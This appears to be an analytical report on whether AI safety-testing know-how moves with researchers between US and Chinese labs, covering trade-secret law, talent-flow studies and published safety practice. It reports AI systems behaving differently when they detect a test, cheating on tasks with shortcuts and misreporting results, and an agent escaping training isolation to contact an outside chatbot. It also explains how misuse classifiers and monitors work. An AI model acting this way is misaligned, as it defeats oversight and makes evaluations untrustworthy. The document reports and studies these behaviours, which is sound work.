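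In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would. Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions but described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

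Each trade-secret count carried up to ten years in prison. Rosen (2026), in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, reports that Ding received 11 months and 29 days in total. The guideline range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too lenient.

As of October 2026, the Justice Department was appealing to have the espionage counts reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding had founded, on a start-up program that had invested in it, and on three entities linked to the program. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's achievements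 in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

The Ding case is relevant to deterrence, though it has no direct connection with safety practice. Ding took documents about chips and data centers, which are codified knowledge, and he was caught with copies. Engineers who read about the case learn that prosecutors will pursue somebody for years over AI secrets, and Chinese investors learn that backing such a person can bring sanctions. But they don't learn exactly how much a tester may say in a meeting about how her old team worked.

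US trade-secret law, however, generally leaves people free to use the general skill and experience they gained in a job. A tester may not recite her old lab's confidential test questions, even from memory, but she may still use her ability to recognize a bad prompt. The law therefore restricts knowledge that could be written down more than the kind of patience and judgment that the Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov. If the most valuable part of safety testing is tacit, legal risk should do less to prevent its transfer than to prevent the theft of written material.

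It is also unclear how much the risk deters anyone. 华尔街见闻 described technical details as leaking most often through job interviews, where candidates quietly tell a competitor how their team does things. It was describing hiring among Chinese companies, where people may worry less about prosecution than an engineer in California with a pending green card application. Still, a candidate who talks that freely about training methods would presumably answer a question about safety tests, if the interviewer thought to ask.

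### The contrarian view of returnees

The previous section cited a study in which scientists in China did better work after a returnee arrived. In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doubt that returnees are so valuable to China. They call this a "contrarian view" and support it with evidence about who returns, what they produce afterward, and how China benefits from those who stay abroad.

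Much of the evidence on returnees comes from the Youth Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government program that recruits young scientists from overseas. Scientists who accepted an award typically ranked in the top 15 percent of their peers by publications, while those who declined ranked in the top 10 percent and held more senior posts. A separate 2022 review found that awardees published 30 percent less after they returned.

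Their main example of someone who helped China from abroad is the physicist Gao Huajian, who left Brown University and a research institute in Singapore for Tsinghua University in January 2024, after about 40 years overseas. In the years before his return, he worked in China for more than two months a year. Much earlier, while at a German institute, he had served as overseas director of a national laboratory in Shenyang. He trained 35 doctoral students and mentored 37 postdoctoral researchers, more than 20 of whom went to China and became leading figures in research. Chinese colleagues therefore had decades to learn from him before he moved.

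Hannas and colleagues concluded that this kind of sharing already rivals the knowledge in a returnee's head, which becomes less relevant with time anyway. That loss of relevance seems especially serious for AI. A tester who left a US lab in 2024 learned to test on models that are now far behind the best. Her lists of prompts may be useless by now, though her sense of when to distrust a low score could stay useful longer.

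However, the paper has large gaps as a guide to AI companies. Gao is one academic in mechanics and materials, and Hannas and colleagues asked for broader research into how typical he is. The figures for awardees count publications, and a company's safety tester may never publish. A tester who joined ByteDance and transformed its testing without publishing would count as a complete loss. The gap between the top 10 and top 15 percent is also small, and both groups are strong.

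The argument about sharing from abroad is weaker for frontier labs than for universities. Gao could openly hold posts in two countries and lecture on his work in both. An Anthropic employee can't spend two months a year advising a Chinese rival on its tests, and Ding kept his work with two China-based companies secret from Google. If researchers at US labs can share much less while they stay, they have more left to bring when they leave, so what a returnee knows matters more in AI than it did in Gao's field.

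Other evidence on returning scientists only partly conflicts with CSET's. According to a Times Higher Education headline, top scientists are leading the departures from the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the best tend to stay. But in the same article, Lizzi Lee said that returnees face bureaucratic and political constraints and that some lose their international collaborators, which might help explain why they publish less. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reported that institutions that took in more returnees later had more active researchers and more publications overall. Returnees could well publish less themselves while the people around them publish more, and the second effect matters more for safety practice.

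### Where the two cases disagree

People who think that carriers matter and people who doubt it could accept nearly all of these studies. They disagree about how AI labs and the people in them behave, and mainly about these points:

- How much of safety testing can a competent team learn from papers and its own mistakes?
- Have people who ran dangerous-capability tests at US labs actually gone to Chinese ones, or have the moves involved almost only people who build models?
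- Do researchers who build models at a US lab learn how its safety tests work, or do they just hear the results?
- When a Chinese lab hires someone with safety experience, does it give her colleagues, computing power and a say in release decisions?
- Does the fear of prosecution stop people from using their judgment in a new job, or only from copying files?
- Does a tester's skill stay useful for years, or does it go out of date with the models she learned on?
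- Could a Chinese lab get the same help from published work, visits or outside testers, or from staff who trained entirely in China?

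## How much of AI safety practice is unwritten

AI companies now publish a great deal about their safety work. With each major model they usually release a system card, which describes what the model can do, how staff tested it and which safeguards it has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. The two are the same model, but Fable is open to the public and has stricter safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers how the company handles a model from training to release.

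A competent team that read all of this still couldn't do everything these companies do. It might lack one person's skill, a group's shared experience, or a tool that the company built and kept in-house. Whether researchers who move between labs matter depends on which of these the team lacks.

### Drawing out a dangerous ability

Full elicitation is an aim that AI companies' safety policies have in common, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. (METR is a research organization that tests AI models.)

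Anthropic described much of how it tries to do this. A model that refuses to answer can look like one that doesn't know the answer, so where refusals got in the way, Anthropic tested an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Its test of whether models can exploit known flaws in browser software allowed 300 turns per attempt, and in one version a program prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. That short program, which any lab could write, replaces part of the imaginary engineer's sense of when to stop.

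In biology and chemistry, results depend more on who is questioning the model. Anthropic had some of its own science fellows try to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, and they found they needed their knowledge of the subject to phrase questions that got useful answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model also caught more of its mistakes.

Outside experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts thought its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while another gave it 0, meaning it added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Anthropic published the scale, so a newcomer could use it, but she couldn't tell from the scores whether the dissenting chemist was stricter, had a harder problem or asked worse questions. A lab that had hired only that chemist might have concluded that its model was harmless.

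The missing skill here belongs to individuals, but many of them are biologists and chemists, whom China has in large numbers, rather than AI engineers. A researcher who changes labs could add experience of putting such people to work with a model. In another exercise, Anthropic's partner paired each of five biologists with a language-model expert and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell general microbiologists' plans from those of plant disease specialists. Because every biologist worked with a language-model expert, the exercise doesn't show how much those experts contributed.

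A lab can also make up for weak testing by being cautious. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The company has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out. Any lab could adopt the same rule without hiring a skilled tester, if it were willing to restrict some models that would have turned out to be harmless.

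### Teaching a model what to refuse

A model should refuse to help somebody poison a neighbor but still tell a worried parent which household products are poisonous. Anthropic's account of how it trains for this is short. After the model learns from a large body of text, Anthropic trains it further to align its behavior with the values in a document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Paid crowd workers choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones. The account omits how many examples the training uses, in what proportions, and what Anthropic tried that didn't work.

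Anthropic disclosed more about results. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. On Anthropic's website, safety instructions in the system prompt (text that the company places before each conversation) improved its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair of models, from June, also reports that those models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the system prompt largely dealt with the problem while staff worked on the training.

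Even with all its know-how, Anthropic released models that were worse than their predecessors in some respects. Its staff found the faults by measuring them, then fixed them. Another team could do the same by writing a few thousand harmful and harmless requests and counting the wrong answers. That team mostly lacks training data and the related software, which stay with a team and its tools. A recruit from Anthropic might save her new lab months by saying which approaches had wasted time, but the lab could make progress without her.

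### Choosing a threshold for misuse alarms

A misuse classifier is a program that monitors a model's conversations and flags those that look dangerous. Anthropic described its classifier system for cyberattacks in some detail. A simple detector screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity, and passes anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's products, an older and weaker model answers the requests that Fable 5.1 isn't allowed to answer.

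A reader who built the same system would still have to decide how readily it should flag requests. Suppose one of 10,000 requests is harmful, and a classifier catches 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. It will almost certainly catch the harmful request, but it will also flag about 50 harmless ones, so only about 2 percent of its flags will be correct.

The ratio is this bad because harmful requests are rare. If ten of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the same classifier would raise about five false alarms for each true one. A lab that matched another company's published rates but had different users could therefore face a very different workload.

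Now suppose that a less suspicious setting catches only 90 percent of harmful requests but wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless ones. For a service that receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, the two settings compare as follows:

| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More suspicious (99% and 0.5%) | 10 | about 50,000 | about 50 |
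| Less suspicious (90% and 0.1%) | 100 | about 10,000 | about 11 |

The stricter setting stops 90 more harmful requests a day and flags about 40,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 440 for each additional harmful request it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Blocking a request makes sense when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *p* is the probability that the request is harmful, *M* is the harm from letting a harmful one through, and *F* is the harm from blocking a harmless one. The formula is standard, but nobody can look up *M* for a question about a pathogen.

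Companies set the threshold for triggering safeguards by policy, and they revise it. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when it launched Fable 5 in June, that it had tuned the model's safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. It kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at cyberattacks, but it also reduced false alarms from the level at Fable 5's launch. A newcomer can't infer the threshold from the 5 percent figure, because it combines true and false alarms and counts sessions rather than requests.

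She would also have to decide what happens after an alarm. At the more suspicious setting, spending two minutes reviewing each alarm would take about 1,700 hours of work for each day's traffic. Anthropic's switch to an older model makes a false alarm less harmful, since the user still gets an answer, and that justifies a more suspicious setting. OpenAI also investigates afterward. It uses AI agents together with human reviewers, who can combine evidence from several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article on OpenAI's November document.

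Someone who has run such a system presumably knows which alarms her team learned to ignore and which it later regretted ignoring. But much of that experience comes from the team's records, which she can't take with her. Her new lab will start collecting its own records as soon as it has users.

### Models that recognize a test

A model might behave well in a test only because it has detected the test. In its June card, Anthropic reported that its newest model often detected that it was being evaluated, and that its output did not always show this. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to find the cases that the output doesn't show.

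For the November card for Mythos 5.2, an investigator with such tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice by the model. The card reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

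Cheema complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Without one, readers don't know how far to discount the model's good results. In June, Anthropic had published one way to look for such effects. It dampened an earlier model's awareness that it was being graded and found that this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The idea is therefore public, but using it requires tools that can read and alter a model's internal activity. A Chinese lab has full access to its own models and could build such tools if it had a team that knew how.

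OpenAI also has test data that outsiders lack. Before employees may use a model in their ordinary work, the company tests it partly by replaying records of real internal coding tasks, 日本時事新聞 reported. These are probably harder for a model to distinguish from real work than tasks invented for a test. No employee could legally take this data to a competitor.

One outside researcher used a much quicker method, which took only a couple of days. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark. With that line, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent, while Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice called the work very tentative, but anyone who reads the post can repeat the comparison.

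Interpreting the transcripts was harder than running the test. In related tests, peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and suspected the grader was faulty, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Individuals hold this kind of skepticism, and they often acquire it by being fooled. Once someone describes the mistake, though, others can learn to check for it.

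### Stopping a training run or a release

OpenAI has published who makes its release decisions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. The November document describes three stages for a model, which are research, use by employees and public release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm.

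An incident on September 20 shows what such procedures leave undecided. According to 日本時事新聞, an AI agent in training got around its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

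OpenAI now has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This will help if staff spent the two and a half hours working out how to stop the job, but it won't make much difference if they were deciding whether the alarm was serious. Anyone who took part would know which they were doing and could explain it in a few minutes.

Some decisions to slow development predate the rules for making them. When OpenAI slowed development in August, it cited the model that had broken out during a cyber test and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework. It was also rewriting that framework because it considered it outdated, eWeek reported. In late September, OpenAI argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) should continue without structured safety documentation. It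 was still working on a framework to codify the practice, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

OpenAI had therefore made serious decisions about pausing before it finished writing down how to make them. But within three months of the August announcement, it had published guidelines for training and a description of its reviews, so at least some of what was unwritten in the summer could be written down.

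Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold may be harder to codify. OpenAI wrote in its governance framework that this decision partly reflects a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 could not dramatically accelerate AI research. Its most important reason was that its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic had also seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

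In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's decision about the next model. He pointed to METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He also wanted to know what score on the biology tests would have triggered a higher danger level. He thinks Anthropic gathers data and then decides by "vibes", but that most of the resulting decisions are good.

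If he is right, much of this judgment is held collectively by people who have used the same model and argued about it. A researcher who leaves takes her own impressions and her memory of the arguments. She can tell her new colleagues what persuaded the others, but they have to form their own view of their lab's model.

### Whether other teams can repeat the tests

National AI safety institutes have tried to develop common methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, partly to learn how to test a model jointly. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise across several languages, in which the network also compared AI graders with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

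The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

UK AISI, the British institute, reported that the highest safety pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for another. An earlier exercise, which used conversations instead of agent tasks, produced rates up to about 99 percent. Because these rates measure how safely the models behaved, and the tasks and models differed between exercises, they don't show whether two testers with the same instructions would agree.

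The exercises are still relevant because government testers met three times largely to work out methods, so existing instructions had evidently left them with questions. They also shared the answers across several countries without anyone changing jobs.

Even one company can get different results from what is meant to be the same test. Anthropic recently updated its software for a set of multiple-choice virology questions. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. A lab using these scores to decide which model was more dangerous would have reached a different answer with each version. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter for its risk assessment, and all four scores are far above the human experts' average of 0.221.

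Safeguards can also change a score. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but TechSpot reported that Fable scored 55.8 percent on a coding benchmark and Mythos scored 60.9 percent. An outside team that tried to reproduce the higher score with Fable, the public version, might blame its own prompts for the shortfall. A careful note about software versions and settings would prevent this confusion without an experienced colleague's help.

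A team can also repeat a test exactly and draw the wrong conclusion from the result. Anthropic plans to retire an automated biology test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the model's design would work in a laboratory. Before Anthropic disclosed this doubt, another lab might have kept relying on the test, and an employee who moved there from Anthropic could have warned it.

Experienced testers don't rely on documents alone. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. But it based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR found the model weaker at tasks that needed judgment, which matched what the employee had noticed. Like most of the laser builders Collins studied, METR didn't have to hire anyone to learn what it needed,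 because it could talk to people who had done the work.

### Secret, tacit or unknown

System cards leave out some information only because it is secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it withholds some material, including many of its early indicators that AI is accelerating its research. It considers these indicators sensitive. METR said it could not disclose one source it used in its assessment. Such information could be published, and a Chinese lab could then read it without hiring anyone.

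One way to separate secrets from skills is to ask what a company's staff could write down in a few weeks if their employer told them to. Nobody has measured this, so the following division is a judgment based on what the companies have disclosed:

| Activity | What staff could write down | What would probably stay with people |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out dangerous abilities | Prompts, computing budgets and rules for when to stop | A sense of what to ask next and when to distrust a low score |
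| Training refusals | Training examples, their proportions and failed attempts | Fairly little, because a team can measure its mistakes |
| Setting classifier thresholds | The threshold, error rates and the cost assigned to each error | Some feel for which alarms deserve attention |
| Detecting test awareness | Software, scoring instructions and known ways to be fooled | Skill at reading a plausible transcript skeptically |
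| Halting training or release | Criteria, past arguments and timelines of incidents | A group's shared judgment of its own model |

Secrets seem to account for more of the gap than skills do, at least in refusal training and classifier thresholds. The argument that researchers carry unwritten know-how between labs is stronger for elicitation and reading transcripts, where it is harder to replace a person with a longer document.

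Nobody knows some of what is missing, so that part is neither secret nor tacit. If Anthropic has no good estimate of how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, an employee who leaves for a lab in Beijing can't bring one. The same is true of estimates of the harm that results from letting a dangerous request through.

A company could test how much of its know-how is unwritten. It could give two equally able teams the same model and the company's complete internal manual, and lend one team an experienced tester for a week. If both teams found the same abilities in the model, the manual would be enough, and outsiders would lack only what the company keeps secret. If the team with the tester found more, the difference would show roughly what she knew that wasn't in the manual.

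## How many researchers move, in which direction, and to do what

Think tanks and newspapers have tried to count the AI researchers who move between the United States and China, and their figures can look contradictory. By one count, nearly nine in ten Chinese researchers who worked in the United States six years earlier were still at US institutions. By another, China has overtaken the United States as the place where most top AI researchers work. Both can be right. They cover AI researchers in general, so neither measures safety practice.

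### One hundred researchers, six years later

Sheehan and Zhuang started from a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were doing research at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were at institutions in other countries. This is close to the long-run pattern, in which about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed.

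The sample is only a hundred people, so even if they were a random draw, the true share who went to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent. The sample also leaves out everyone who arrived after 2019. The original data came from MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute. MacroPolo (2020) counted an institution as American if its headquarters were in the US, and it included graduate students. By that rule, someone at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing works at a US institution, so a few of the 87 may live in China.

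Of the 87, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors, and 6 are finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of the 41 work for one of seven large technology companies, such as Google, Meta or Nvidia. Of the ten who left, five became professors in China, two founded companies (one of them Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI), and two took senior posts at large technology firms. So only about four of the 100 went into Chinese industry in six years, and industry is where a frontier lab's safety practice would be most useful.

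Younger researchers may be less settled. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA, a business news site, that about 30 percent of the AI researchers in the student's circle return to China. That is one person's impression, but Chinese companies evidently think students are worth pursuing. Ant Group and Kuaishou were among those with booths at NeurIPS to recruit returnees.

### China's share of the field

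The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, covers a much larger group. Of the NeurIPS 2025 authors they traced, 41 percent worked in China, up from 27 percent in 2022, and 34 percent worked in the United States, down from 46 percent.

NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these authors, about 40 percent, according to ifeng's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article that Ma wrote for the Washington Post. The career histories came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to the conference. Researchers enter their own histories there, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026). Ma and Yang used AI coding tools to process the data, and people checked the results.

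With a sample this large, chance would shift the shares by only about one percentage point. A bigger worry is that authors who fill in a complete history may differ from those who don't. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives more precise shares of 40.6 percent for China and 34.2 percent for the United States, a Chinese lead of 6.4 points. To cancel that lead, the US share among authors outside the sample would have to exceed the Chinese share by about 4 points. This is possible, but there is no obvious reason to expect it.

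The Economist similarly found that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Ma and Yang put the share with a Chinese first degree at 57 percent, so the two counts evidently differ in their samples or definitions.

For safety know-how, the choice of conference is a bigger problem than the sampling. Ma and Yang describe NeurIPS authors as people who make models more capable, cheaper to run or easier to adapt. They don't list safety testing. Someone who spends three years testing whether models can help make a pathogen may never submit a paper to NeurIPS, in which case neither study would count her move to Beijing.

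### Why both results can be true

The two studies follow different people. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked where the members of a 2019 group went. Ma and Yang selected a new group in 2025, many of whom had presumably published nothing in 2019. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and about four times as many in 2025, so the earlier group is now a small part of the field.

The ten researchers who left for China made up 1.5 percent of the 2019 sample. If the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers, people like them would make up about 0.4 percent of authors in 2025. Over the same period, China's share rose from 11 to 41 percent. Returns by researchers already established in the United States in 2019 therefore explain almost none of the increase.

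The growth in the share of Chinese-educated AI researchers working in China seems to come mostly from people who never left. In 2019, 37 percent of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree were studying or working at Chinese institutions. Ma and Yang put the share working in China at 57 percent in 2022 and 69 percent in 2025. They attribute the latest rise to jobs in China's AI industry and to tighter US visa rules.

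These percentages don't separate people who stayed in China from those who took a doctorate abroad and came back, but other evidence suggests that staying has become more common. In 2022, 42 percent of top researchers worked outside their home country, down 13 percentage points from 2019, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers have never held a post outside China.

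Someone who has only studied and worked in China can't have learned safety testing by working in a US lab. So China's growing share of top researchers isn't evidence that American safety practice is spreading there. If anything, it means more and more of the people building Chinese models would have to learn that practice from a colleague or in some other way.

The shares for 2022 differ slightly depending on who reports them:

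| Year | Working in the US | Working in China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 42% | 28% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | Ma and Yang |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% | Ma and Yang |

Sheehan and Zhuang quote the results of MacroPolo's 2022 tracker. Ma and Yang continue the same series, so their higher US figure probably reflects a recount under slightly different rules. Leaving out authors whose workplace is unknown can't fully explain the difference, because that would raise both shares, and Ma and Yang's figure for China is lower. Counting graduate students differently, or American companies' laboratories in China, could raise one share and lower the other. This is a guess, but whichever figures are right, the US share fell by at least 8 points between 2022 and 2025, and China's rose by at least 13.

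### What "30 to one" compares

*In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes that one as a researcher who moved from the United States to China. A reader could easily conclude that one Chinese researcher goes home for every 30 who stay.

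Ma and Yang's ratio compares the number of people with Chinese first degrees who work in the United States with the number of people with American first degrees who work in China. It leaves out almost all returnees, including Yang Zhilin, whose first degree is from Tsinghua. The ratio was 46 to one in 2022, so people with American first degrees are still rare in China, but less so than they were.

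It also describes where people work, not how many moved in a year. *The Myth of China's "AI Talent Pipeline"* reports that Chinese researchers made up 38 percent of those at US institutions in 2022, and Ma and Yang found that the share had since risen by 4 points. A 42 percent share would be about 1,500 people in the 2025 sample, and the ratio then implies that about 50 people with American first degrees work in China.

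Ma and Yang put China's "net loss" in 2025 at 1,729 researchers, which is roughly the number in their sample who took a first degree in China minus the number who work there. Those losses built up over whole careers, so the figure can't be compared with a count of one year's returns.

### Moves between companies

In April 2026 the Financial Times counted more than 30 researchers who had returned to China from US AI labs within a year. This is the most useful figure because it covers labs rather than a conference. It is probably too low, since newspapers are more likely to hear about a vice president's move than a junior tester's. Still, the flow is small compared with other moves. Times Higher Education reported that thousands of Chinese researchers in all fields are leaving the United States. Within China, Tencent hired about 30 people from ByteDance's Seed in a year.

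The 2019 sample offers a rough check. It had ten returns per 100 people over six years, or about 1.7 percent a year. If Ma and Yang's sample is typical, about 3,700 NeurIPS 2025 authors have a Chinese first degree and work in the United States. At that rate, about 60 of them would return each year. If four in ten went into industry, as in the 2019 sample, Chinese companies would gain about 25 people a year. This leaves out lab staff who don't publish, and returns may have become more common since 2019. Still, two very different methods both give estimates in the tens of people a year.

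Recruiters are trying to draw more researchers back to China. Headhunters in Beijing have been offering Silicon Valley pay to Chinese-born engineers and researchers at Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from May. Zijing Wu wrote in a Financial Times column, *لماذا تخسر أمريكا نجوم الذكاء الاصطناعي الصينيين؟* (2026), that even people who had chosen to stay in the United States were starting to return in mid-career. Their return matters more for know-how than a rise in the number of new graduates going home, because mid-career researchers have had years to learn how a lab works.

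None of the reasons people gave the columnist concerned safety. Several Chinese founders found it easier to start a company at home, partly because they knew more people there. One thought his start-up would have been worth at least ten times as much in the United States, but he saw better prospects in China for developing applications such as self-driving cars.

The best-known researchers to move have publicly reported roles in building models. Wu Yonghui, who left Google to lead ByteDance's Seed, was first author on Google's 2016 paper on neural machine translation. Yao Shunyu worked on AI agents at OpenAI before he moved to Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. Alibaba has reportedly hired Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind to help develop its Qwen models. These descriptions don't include testing for dangerous abilities, although a job title leaves out much of what a person has done and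 seen.

Researchers also move from China to the US, and at least one has gone from Alibaba to Meta. An older example is Kaiming He, who did some of this century's most cited research at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. He is now a professor at MIT and works for Google DeepMind, according to ifeng. Someone who makes this move could bring a Chinese lab's safety practices to an American one, or might just leave the Chinese lab with one fewer person who knows them.

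Many more Chinese researchers work in US labs than leave them for China in any one year. ifeng cites a leaked list on which half the original members of Meta's superintelligence team came from China. It also cites an analysis by The Economist, which found that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. These people could return to China one day, but the figures don't show how many have worked on safety.

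### How many could carry safety practice

None of these studies and newspaper counts records whether the researchers who moved had done safety work, so any estimate of how many could carry safety know-how rests on an assumption. Suppose 30 researchers a year return from US labs, and they are as likely as their former colleagues to have worked on safety. If 2 percent of a lab's research staff do safety work, about three people who could carry such know-how would return every five years, and if 10 percent do, about three would return every year.

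The range of 2 to 10 percent is a guess, because AI companies seldom say how many of their researchers work on safety. The share also depends on how safety work is defined. A narrow definition might include only people who test for dangerous abilities or build safeguards, while a broad one would include everyone who has helped train a model to refuse harmful requests. The table shows how the result changes with the share, and with twice as many returns as the Financial Times counted. The last column gives the chance that none of a year's 30 returnees has done safety work, which is (1 − *s*)³⁰ for a share *s* if each returnee is an independent draw.

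| Share doing safety work | Possible carriers a year, 30 returns | Possible carriers a year, 60 returns | Chance of none among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 74% |
| 2% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 3 | 21% |
| 10% | 3 | 6 | 4% |
| 20% | 6 | 12 | 0.1% |

Returnees may well differ from the colleagues they leave behind. Chinese companies mostly want people who can build better models, so safety researchers are probably less likely than other researchers to get an offer. If they were half as likely to get and accept one, the estimated number of possible carriers would fall by about half. The estimate also counts everyone who brings safety experience to China, including those whose new employers never use it, so the number of actual carriers must be lower still.

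This estimate would be fairly easy to improve. Some reports on new models list contributors by the work they did, including safety work. A researcher with the names of the 30 or so returnees could look for them in those lists and ask anyone not listed what their job had involved. With so few people, three or four clear cases would be more informative than another survey of conference authors.

Even a few carriers could matter, since one visitor from Moscow was enough to teach the Glasgow physicists how to measure sapphire. There are also few labs to reach. Only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on pretraining, according to a recruiter cited by ChinaTechNews. If no two carriers went to the same company, three a year could reach all of them in four years. At 0.6 a year it would take 20 years, and most of what the first carriers knew would be out of date by then.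 Researchers who move between Chinese companies could spread the knowledge faster, but only if the first company to hire a carrier had learned something from her.

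## DeepSeek and its mostly China-trained staff

DeepSeek has built models close to the frontier with a staff that mostly trained in China. When it released V4 in April 2026, it estimated from reasoning tests that the model was about three to six months behind the best American ones (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The company is therefore a natural case for studying what a Chinese lab can do without researchers who bring know-how from American labs.

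DeepSeek chose to rely on young domestic talent while other labs spent heavily on returnees, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a newsletter article based on an interview with the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng. ChinaTalk's *deepseek the view from china* reports that the company prefers candidates born around 1998 with no more than five years of work experience. That preference would rule out most senior people at US labs, wherever they were born.

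### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

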